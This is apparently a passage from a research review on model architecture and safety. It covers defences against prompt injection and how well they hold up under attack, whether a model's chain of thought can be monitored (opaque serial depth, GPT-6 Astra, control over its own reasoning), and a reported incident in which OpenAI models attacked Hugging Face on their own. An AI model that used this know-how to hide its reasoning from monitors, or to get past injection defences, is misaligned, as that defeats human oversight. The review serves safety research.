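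ASIDE also lowered the average success rate of prompt injection. On the text and code parts of the BIPIA benchmark, the rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% and from 15.3% to 8.8%, respectively. On the two parts of another benchmark, StruQ, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. The last average is misleading because nearly all of the improvement came from Qwen3 and Mistral. The average for the other four models fell only from 50.2% to 49.4%.

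### Detecting the role and acting on it

Zverev and colleagues trained linear probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens inside Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, the probes were 100% accurate from the input onward. With segment embeddings, they were also 100% accurate at the input, but their accuracy later fell to about the level of the plain model. Segment embeddings did not consistently improve separation, even though they gave the network the same information at the start as ASIDE did.

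Another experiment shows that the network uses the rotation. The researchers took a trained ASIDE model and gave the planted instructions unrotated embeddings, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then followed those instructions almost twice as often.

Fine-tuning has to teach a network to ignore orders in rotated text, because the rotation alone cannot. Ordinary examples teach this indirectly, since the task is always in the unrotated part and the material in the rotated part. The comparison shows that ASIDE benefits more from this training than the other versions do. The comparison doesn't include a rotated model without fine-tuning, which would show the effect of structure alone.

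### One rotation, several kinds of training

A later test of ASIDE was much less favorable. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-wrote ASIDE, applied it to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that had already been post-trained. They tried the rotation with ordinary examples and with SecAlign's preference loss and data, training either all the weights or only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model.

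| Training | Rotation | Followed planted instructions (SEP) | Utility (SEP) | AgentDojo tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 71.3% | 93.0% | 63.2% |
| Ordinary examples, adapters | Off | 80.0% | 95.4% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary examples, adapters | On | 2.1% | 62.5% | 8.4% |
| SecAlign, adapters | On | 0.3% | 10.5% | 8.4% |
| Ordinary examples, all weights | On | 8.7% | 89.6% | 9.5% |
| SecAlign, all weights | On | 0.2% | 9.6% | 5.3% |

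Comparing the second and third rows, which are the controlled comparison, shows that the rotation greatly changes both security and usefulness. Some of the apparent security comes from broken output, because 23.6% of the rotated model's SEP answers were missing, empty or cut off at the length limit. The remaining rows keep the rotation but change the training, and their utility ranges from about 10% to 90%, so the effect of the rotation depends heavily on the training that accompanies it.

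The AgentDojo failures often happened before the model had received any rotated text. The rotation affects only tool output in this test, and the version with all its weights trained on ordinary examples received no tool output in 79 of the 95 tasks. The problem must therefore be in the retrained weights. Zverev and colleagues' results did not reveal it because neither their training examples nor their tests involved tools.

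### Attention gates and marks inside the network

Shilov and colleagues instead proposed giving each attention head a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its attention weights before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The gates depend on whether each token is trusted. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an instruction in a web page, gates of 0.9 and 0.1 change the shares to 90% and 10%.

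All the gates start out equal, so the rescaling cancels them and the model behaves exactly as before until the gates are set. With gates set by hand to apply the same reduction to untrusted text in every head, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.5% of the time and the model solved 50.8% of tasks under attack. With learned gates, the figures were 1.1% and 59.6%.

The gates were trained with SecAlign's loss and data and compared with adapters trained the same way. The most successful adaptive attack without access to the model's weights worked 97% of the time against the original gpt-oss-20b, 85% against the adapters and 10% against the gates. An attack that used the weights reached a 50% success rate even against the gates, although it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the adapters. The gates also did less damage to ordinary question answering than the adapters did.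 But the gates differ from the adapters in size as well as structure, with 18,432 trained weights instead of 38 million, and having so few may itself protect the model's other abilities. On AgentDyn, another agent test, the gates reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B solved when not under attack from 33.7% to 18.3%.

Penman ran more controls on one set of training examples, many of which contained planted instructions. His own method, the overlay, uses small networks to change the activations of data tokens in a frozen Qwen3.5-9B. The last column is for TensorTrust, a test whose attacks were unlike anything in the training examples.

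| Training | How the model sees which text is data | Separation (SEP) | Utility (SEP) | Attack success (TensorTrust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No mark | 24.3% | 92.5% | 35.3% |
| Adapters | No mark | 97.8% | 63.8% | 11.6% |
| Adapters | Special tokens | 98.1% | 68.4% | 7.7% |
| Adapters, SecAlign loss | Special tokens | 95.4% | 14.7% | 26.2% |
| Vectors only | Learned vector in each layer but the first | 98.4% | 92.9% | 13.1% |
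| Overlay | Learned change in each layer but the first | 98.8% | 93.1% | 6.4% |

The adapters without a mark reached 97.8% separation, so training can produce high separation on this test without any new structure. But those models also ignored many genuine extra instructions, which is why their utility is low. Putting the marks inside the network avoided this loss of utility. The high separation scores are less impressive because SEP resembles Penman's training examples, and TensorTrust is the harder test.

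Penman's learned vectors worked well, although segment embeddings, which are also learned vectors, had little effect in Zverev and colleagues' experiments. Penman's vectors act in nearly every layer, and his examples directly reward a model for ignoring planted instructions. Either difference could explain the result. Training segment embeddings and ASIDE on Penman's examples would help separate the two explanations.

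Penman also found errors in the tests. SEP's published grader sometimes matches a short answer inside an unrelated word and so counts the planted instruction as followed. He also reports three defects in the TensorTrust code used for ASIDE, which make ASIDE's 8.6-point average improvement on that test less certain.

### Why a mark is not a guarantee

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee separation in an ordinary transformer. Part of their argument concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the network's internal numbers. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

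½ · (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. For the embedding of "send" in an ordinary model, TV is 0 and the best anyone can do is guess. ASIDE raises it to 1 at the input. In later layers, Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap rather than proving it.

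The rest of their argument doesn't depend on whether the network can detect the role. Data tokens still influence the computation that determines what the model does, and a finite set of training examples cannot show that the model will respond correctly to every possible wording. This applies to rotations and to learned gates that never close completely. The experiments are consistent with this argument. An attacker with the model's weights defeated Penman's overlay in 72% of cases, and in 14% after Penman trained it against such attacks.

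All these methods produce what this report calls preferences. A hard limit would require an architecture that blocks untrusted text from the computation that chooses actions. Penman describes one such system, CaMeL, in which one model plans the actions from the user's request alone and another, which has no access to tools, reads the documents. CaMeL cannot follow steps written in a document, even when the user wants it to.

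## Visible reasoning: network depth, GPT-6 Astra and what can be read in a model's text

If a planted instruction takes control of an assistant, its developers may still find out from what the assistant writes before it acts. Most leading language models are now reasoning models, which write out their steps in a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer or use a tool. Developers have other AI models read this text and flag signs of harmful plans. A model's monitorability is how well an overseer can detect particular aspects of its actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

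In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*).

A model's architecture partly determines how much of its reasoning appears in its chain of thought. This became a public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI reportedly changed the architecture of its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

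### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, argues that developers can watch a model's chain of thought for an intent to misbehave, but that this opportunity may be fragile. Part of the argument concerns the structure of the transformer.

The same structure limits state tracking, because one forward pass can perform only a certain number of steps in sequence. A result can return to the bottom layer only as a written token, so the model has to write out intermediate results to complete a long chain of dependent steps.

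Suppose a transformer has 40 layers and needs 10 of them for each step of a calculation, where each step uses the result of the previous one. It can do four steps in one pass. For a ten-step calculation, it has to write down the result of the fourth step, continue to the eighth, write that down too, and finish in a third pass. A reader therefore sees at least two intermediate results.

This is a hard limit for tasks that need that many steps in sequence, although, as with state tracking, proofs that a task has no shortcut usually rest on unproved conjectures. The model has to write something to get past the limit, but it doesn't have to be plain English. Readability is only a tendency the model picks up in pretraining, where it learns to use words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning rewards a CoT for leading to correct answers, whether or not anyone can follow it.

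The limit also doesn't require a model to write out its reasoning on tasks that fit into one pass, though the model may still do so from habit.

### Counting the steps between readable tokens

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much a model can do without writing, because it is unclear whether a normalization step counts as a layer or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure, which breaks the network's computation into a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output.

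Different circuits can compute the same function, so a network's depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of weights. Otherwise, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are the tokens.

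Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four products in two rounds, apply ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four products in two rounds | 3 |
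| Total | | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes two rounds because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. With 16 units per layer instead of four, each sum would take four rounds and the total would be 13. Widening the layers therefore adds little depth, while each extra layer adds all the rounds needed to compute it.

For Google's Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, the same method gives an upper bound of

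4370 + 8 · log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the bound is 4,490. Halving the length of the text removes only 8 steps. The term with T comes from attention, which has to sum over all the tokens. Four of the model's 26 layers attend to the whole text, so the factor of 8 would follow if each of them needs two such sums, one for the softmax denominator and one for the weighted mix of values.

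Gemma 3 1B can therefore carry out at most 4,490 operations in a row without producing a token. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many weights, but its bound is 11,662, which is 2.6 times as high.

These figures are upper bounds because finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is generally intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates such bounds automatically. Judging by its results, mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward weights, probably have lower depth than models that use all of them.

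A bound on depth can also be less reassuring than it sounds. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked specialists in circuit complexity about such arguments, and they had so far told him that limiting a circuit's depth is of little use unless the limit is very low.

### A measure that can be settled before training

The result depends on which parts of the computation count as readable. One option is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, but this requires a trained model, so the developer will already have chosen the architecture and paid for the training.

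Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, replaced this judgment with rules. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining first taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code and images as well as prose.
- The outputs are still tokens that got their meaning from this training. Internal vectors and newly invented tokens don't qualify.
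- The developer has not modified the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data.

Training also must not send gradients back through these tokens, because that could turn them into whatever signal is most useful to the next layer. Sheffield and colleagues call the longest path between such points the NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated".

They also allow more powerful operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do. An operation can be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so multiplying an input by a weight and applying ReLU takes one step instead of two. Figures from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

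A developer can calculate NLS depth from the architecture, the training recipe and the way it intends to run the model. But ordinary post-training doesn't change NLS depth, so it would stay the same even if reinforcement learning made a model's CoT unintelligible. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend that developers report NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. Across open-weight models, they found that NLS depth closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years.

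### Ordinary, looped and full-bandwidth transformers

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, runs some of its layers several times on the same token before it produces any output. Each repeat takes the previous pass's output as its input and uses the same weights. Running 40 layers twice takes about as much arithmetic as running 80 different layers once, but the model stores only 40 layers of weights.

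A full-bandwidth transformer passes its internal state from one token to the next, in addition to the token it writes. Results from the top of the network can then return to the bottom without being turned into text.

The table applies this to the 40-layer example, in which each step of a calculation takes 10 layers.

| Architecture | Layers in sequence without readable text | Results it must write, 10 steps | Results it must write, 100 steps |
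|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| Looped, all layers run twice | 80 | 1 | 12 |
| Full-bandwidth | 40 more with every token | 0 | 0 |

Looping twice halves the number of intermediate results the model has to write out, as doubling the layers of an ordinary transformer would. A full-bandwidth transformer may still write fluent text, but the text doesn't have to contain any of the calculation, which is why Sheffield and colleagues consider scaled-up versions of such models especially concerning.

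Recurrent layers need not have the same effect. In a nonlinear RNN, the updates must be computed one after another, so opaque depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. A circuit can combine the updates of the linear RNN layers in models such as Olmo Hybrid and Kimi Linear in pairs, like the swaps in the five-ball task, so their opaque depth grows only with the logarithm of the length, as it does with attention.

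The practical number of loops is uncertain. The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a research survey that Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote at the author's request. Its deepest example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that used an average of 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterward. Larger and newer models loop less. Ouro used four loops, and Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, uses two.

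Computing needs could lead developers to use more loops or fewer. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But the survey describes a long-standing finding that adding parameters works better than adding loops for the same amount of computing power. Loopie's developers say they overcame this disadvantage, but with only two loops.

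### What OpenAI confirmed about Astra

In early September 2026, The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth and that OpenAI had limited its use to keep the chain of thought readable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was true, this seemed to violate one of the AI industry's few red lines. Other critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors might adopt the technique and take it further.

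Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that CoT monitoring was becoming more fragile, but for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with a system card, a report on its safety tests. The card's section on training doesn't describe the architecture.

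| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Astra's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol | Confirmed in OpenAI's system card |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Confirmed by Pachocki, with no figure for either model |
| Monitoring is weakening for reasons unrelated to architecture | Pachocki's explanation |
| Astra is a looped transformer | Reported by The Information |
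| The design resembles Huginn's | Reported by The Information |
| Astra runs three or four loops | A guess in the blog post |

Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping, which implies that Astra uses it. But Pachocki's quoted statements mention only depth, and articles in December still described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much closer to an ordinary transformer than to a full-bandwidth one. At equal depth, a looped model shouldn't be harder to monitor than an ordinary one. A 32-layer network run twice has no more room for unwritten reasoning than a 64-layer network run once, and may have less, because it uses the same weights both times.

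Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who worked on NLS depth at Redwood, was not fully reassured by the statement. He pointed out that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra with many more loops, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and whether the design made it natural to increase the depth greatly in a later training run.

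More layers make an ordinary transformer slower and more expensive to train, and they can't be added once the model is in use. A developer could instead train a looped transformer cheaply with few loops and then run it with more. Huginn shows that this can work, but other looped models became unpredictable when run with more loops than they were trained with. OpenAI has not said which kind Astra is.

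Researchers also have not agreed on how much depth would be too much. Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, proposed that a model still reasons mainly in text if no more than 100,000 operations in a row bypass readable tokens. He estimated that a forward pass of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, takes about 400 operations, using a coarser count than Brown-Cohen and colleagues. GPT-3 could therefore run about 250 forward passes in a row without producing a readable token and still meet his standard. Irving's objection is especially strong here because a circuit of that depth can compute a great deal.

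### Less text and more control over it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of test relevant to how much of a model's reasoning does not appear in its text. No-CoT capability is the difficulty of the tasks a model can do without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured it for OpenAI with mathematics competition problems. The result is a time horizon, roughly how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

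CoT control is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. The CoT-Control test suite has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. Low scores are reassuring for oversight, because a model that can't shape its CoT on request is less likely to be able to disguise its reasoning.

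| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon, mathematics (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| CoT control, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| CoT control (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |

OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control and Astra's tend to be shorter. The older GPT-5.5 scored 1.7% on the same measure. UK AISI warned that the 30.9-minute figure might be too high if similar problems had appeared in Astra's training data. The institute had limited time for its tests and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

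OpenAI also measured monitorability by checking how well a monitor could identify particular behavior from the CoT. Astra scored lower than Sol, mostly because it wrote shorter and less informative CoTs. The difference largely disappeared in longer CoTs, although some remained in tests about health questions and destructive actions. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw both actions and CoT generally did worse.

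These results fit the argument of Korbak and colleagues fairly well. Astra can do more in one pass, so it needs to write less, and when it does write at length, most of its reasoning is still visible in the text. OpenAI also reports finding no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text (*Safety overview*, 2026).

Lower monitorability also makes favorable results on the model's behavior harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned, but in the system card it advises readers to weigh the alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring.

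### Pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave three causes for the decline, none of them architectural. Models now work in more complex settings, where their reasoning blends into conversations with people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those interactions. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining makes them more capable without written reasoning.

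Two months later, OpenAI published a broader study of the question, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examines four possible influences and measures two outcomes, no-CoT capability and CoT control.

| Influence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers the base model's perplexity | Raises no-CoT capability |
| Some changes to the architecture | Raise no-CoT capability |
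| Reinforcement learning | Can raise CoT control |
| Training on model-generated data | Can raise CoT control |

A base model has had no post-training, and a lower perplexity means a lower prediction loss. The effect of pretraining makes sense because next-token prediction scores the model after a single forward pass, so one way to reduce the loss is to work out more within that pass. If a training text gives a problem followed directly by its answer, the model has to find the answer without writing any steps.

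Architecture limits how many steps a model can take silently in one pass, and pretraining affects how much it accomplishes with them. OpenAI's study treats the abilities to reason silently and to reshape a CoT as imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that has these abilities might not use them. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs as developers scale them up.

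The effect of reinforcement learning on CoT control seems to have reversed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that CoT control rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning. According to Tomek Korbak, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. Knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to predict the effect, which apparently depends on the model, the tasks or the details of the reward.

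Pretraining is likely to keep pushing in the same direction. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses OpenAI's measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, predict held-out code. The measurements show no sign that progress is leveling off.

### Whether pretraining explains all of Astra's jump

A strong correlation between perplexity and capability without chain of thought (no-CoT) could hide a separate effect of architecture in one model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, December 5, 2026) finds that models with better perplexity consistently have more no-CoT capability, but that architectural changes can increase this capability further. GPT-6 Astra lies well above the trend fitted to the other models.

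OpenAI's own fit gives a different impression because it includes Astra, and a fitted line tilts toward a point at its end. Suppose five models improve their perplexity in equal steps. The first four have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and the fifth has a time horizon of 64 minutes.

| Trend fitted to | Prediction for the fifth model | Actual result compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
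| First four models | 16 minutes | 4 times as high |
| All five models | 37 minutes | 1.7 times as high |

The line through all five models still accounts for 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so it looks like a good fit. Testing whether a new model departs from the trend requires fitting the trend without that model.

Astra could be above the trend for reasons other than looping. Its training data and post-training may also differ from those of earlier models, and contamination could have inflated its score. But Pachocki's factor of two doesn't rule out a sizable effect of architecture. The blog post on Astra's architecture cites research on open-weight models in which about 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the no-CoT time horizon. The post's author, who took part in that research, isn't very confident in the exact number.

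Astra's horizon was 8.6 times Sol's, or about 3.1 doublings. At 1.3 times the layers per doubling, an increase that large would take 1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3 times as many layers. If Sol were as deep as GPT-4 and Astra twice as deep, the extra depth alone would predict a horizon about six times as long. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's depth, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

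A looped transformer allows an unusually clean experiment. Researchers could run the same trained weights with one loop, two loops and so on, and measure no-CoT capability each time. The data, objective and initial weights would stay the same. A poor result with one loop would need careful interpretation, however, because a model trained with several loops may not work properly with fewer.

Results from UK AISI suggest that the decline is not limited to one model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable have weakened in the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, some of them faster than it expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling their CoTs when asked to. UK AISI writes in its summary of the findings,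 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Developers changed many things from one model to the next, so these trends can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Training can also make a CoT more useful to an overseer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of post-training that rewards CoTs for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a given prompt x is the average of

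log₂ [ p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) ],

where c is the CoT and y is the output. It is high if reading the CoT makes the output much easier to predict.

For example, suppose a model refuses a certain request half the time and complies otherwise. The table gives the mutual information for three ways of writing the CoT.

| What the CoT reveals | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Always whether the model will comply | 1 bit |
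| The right outcome 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Nothing, because the text is the same either way | 0 bits |

The method needs no labels for good or bad behavior. It also needs no monitor during training, which matters because rewarding a model for passing a monitor's checks can teach it to write harmless-looking text without changing its behavior.

Bakker and Anwar, with two colleagues, tested the objective on three models whose chains of thought (CoTs) had become less monitorable through earlier training. One had been trained in a way that compressed its CoT, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The researchers also tried the objective on models with undamaged CoTs. CoT monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the CoT became more relevant to the final answer.

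These experiments change the training objective but not the architecture, so they are good evidence that an objective can change monitorability by itself. The three damaged models are evidence of the same effect in the other direction, because training had lowered their monitorability without changing the architecture.

Such an objective can strengthen a model's habit of writing informative reasoning, but it cannot make writing necessary, because a network that can finish a task in one pass will still be able to do so after the extra training. Mutual information also measures the statistical dependence between the text and the output, not how easily a person can read the text, so the method still relies on the plain language the model learned in pretraining.

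Short, uninformative CoTs caused most of the decline that OpenAI measured in Astra. An objective like this one might reverse that change in what the model writes. The rise in no-CoT capability is harder to undo with such an objective, because it comes from better pretraining and possibly from greater depth.

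## How much architecture matters beside data, initial weights and the objective

The cases so far mostly compare the effects of architecture with those of the training objective. Developers also choose the data and the initial weights, and a skeptic could argue that these matter so much more that the comparison is unimportant.

### The case for data

James Betker (2023), in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, gave the boldest version of this argument after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He wrote that nearly all networks trained on the same dataset, with enough weights and training time, end up at the same point. As examples, he said that large convolutional U-Nets generate the same images as transformers, and that diffusion models generate the same images as autoregressive ones. He concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behavior. The essay contains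 no measurements.

Large diffusion models end up alike if they are trained until they copy their training images, but developers stop training long before that point. Networks trained on the same data can also produce different outputs for new inputs, as the two linear networks at the start of this report did.

### Language models with the same data

A controlled study supports a narrower version of the claim. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on test questions. Checkpoints from one training recipe fall close to a curve of the form

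L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are the lowest losses the model could reach and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one ingredient and trained again from scratch. If the new checkpoints fall on the old curve, that ingredient doesn't affect how progress on general text carries over to the test questions.

Changing the data shifted the curve a lot. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba shifted it only slightly, as did changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings. The table gives test losses for models with about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. The average covers five tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions.

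| Training data | Llama, average | Mamba, average | Llama, MMLU | Mamba, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.04 | 3.88 | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | 4.68 | 4.70 | 4.46 | 4.51 |
| C4 | 4.78 | 4.75 | 5.33 | 5.04 |

On average, the architectures differ by at most 0.16 and the datasets by up to 0.87.

This is strong evidence about data but weak evidence about the objective, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues deliberately used only standard losses. Comparing models at equal loss on general text also leaves out any effect of architecture on how quickly a model reaches that loss. An average over ordinary test questions can miss a specific inability, such as Mamba's trouble tracking five objects. The researchers leave open whether similar curves mean similar behavior. They also cite a training method that starts with a small network and gradually adds layers, which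 changed the relation considerably.

### Do networks arrive at the same representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their internal representations (the lists of numbers that stand for an input) converge, even across different architectures, objectives and data. Similar losses alone would not imply this, because networks with similar losses could still work differently inside.

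Researchers compared pairs of networks by finding each item's nearest neighbors in both and calculating the fraction they shared. If a photo's nearest neighbors are photos 3, 8 and 15 in one network and photos 3, 15 and 40 in the other, the networks share two of three, for a score of 0.67. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when the researchers compared captions with the matching images, but that score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

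This hypothesis weakens Betker's claim as well as seeming to support it, because if networks converge when they learn from different datasets, the choice of dataset matters less too.

Convergence on similar representations would not show that architecture is unimportant, either. Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and deep networks tend to find simple solutions. This bias toward simplicity comes partly from architecture, since even ReLU networks with random weights compute simple functions. A bias shared by every network in a comparison can help make them alike without explaining any of the differences between them.

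Later work found problems with the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that several common similarity scores rise with a network's width even when the two representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one network and counting only similarity above what the shuffled items produced. Most of the convergence in global measures then disappeared, but the similarity in which items were near each other remained.

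In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that agreement extends beyond close neighbors. They connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links and checked which links two networks shared. This overlap also grew with model capacity, but agreement on exact distances was much weaker. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that when the number of neighbors stays small and fixed, agreement between images and text drops if the comparison includes millions of items instead of 1,024. Agreement within one kind of data held up.

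### What brain comparisons can detect

Vision researchers have tried to separate these causes by studying what makes a network's activity resemble the brain's. According to Huh and colleagues, Conwell and colleagues found that training data plays a large role. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports training vision transformers from scratch while varying model size, amount of training and type of image. All three affected the resemblance, separately and in combination, and it was strongest in the largest models trained with the most human-centered photographs. Size was the only architectural factor varied, so the experiment can't show what a different kind of network would do.

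Similarity to the brain may also be a poor test of what architecture changes, because a measure that depends mainly on features networks share will make most designs look alike. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with different architectures, tasks and data, and found that the features most like the brain's were those the networks had in common. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

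### Starting weights that make architectures alike

In most comparisons of architectures, the networks start from random weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* whether better starting weights could remove the differences between architectures. They trained 430 small MLPs (plain dense networks), convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers.

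They found the weights by meta-learning, which trains a network to learn new tasks quickly. For each practice task, the network takes one step from its starting weights θ:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ).

Here ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss on a few examples, α holds a learning rate for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. An outer training loop adjusts θ and α so that the updated weights θ′ do well on further examples of the same task.

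There were three kinds of task:

- **Concepts:** infer a rule from labeled objects that differ in color, shape, size and pattern.
- **Remainders:** infer the function "remainder after dividing by m" from noisy examples, for an unknown m.
- **Characters:** tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each.

The table compares random starting weights with meta-learned ones, using images as input. The concept scores are for five labeled objects. The remainder scores are squared errors after 20 examples, for even values of m up to 40, although meta-training used only odd values. Randomly initialized networks trained for 200 steps, except on remainders, where they soon overfitted and trained for only 10.

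| Network | Concepts, random | Concepts, meta | Characters, random | Characters, meta | Remainder error, random | Remainder error, meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 63.5% | 82.3% | 28.5% | 75.3% | 35.1 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional | 71.7% | 84.2% | 73.6% | 94.9% | 35.4 | 1.2 |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% | 8.3% | 26.0% | 12.6 | 0.9 |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% | 11.9% | 89.6% | 8.8 | 2.5 |

Meta-learning narrowed the gap between the best and worst networks from 8.2 to 3.5 points on concepts and nearly closed it on remainders. On characters, the transformer almost caught up with the convolutional network, but the LSTM stayed so far behind that the overall gap did not shrink.

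The benefit depended on practice with similar tasks. When Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on values of m from 1 to 20 and tested on 21 to 40, every architecture had an error above 50. With 20 examples given as images, the errors were 62 to 89, worse than the 49 to 60 for randomly initialized networks after ten steps. One LSTM kept fitting curves like those from its practice tasks, although the examples clearly pointed to a different function.

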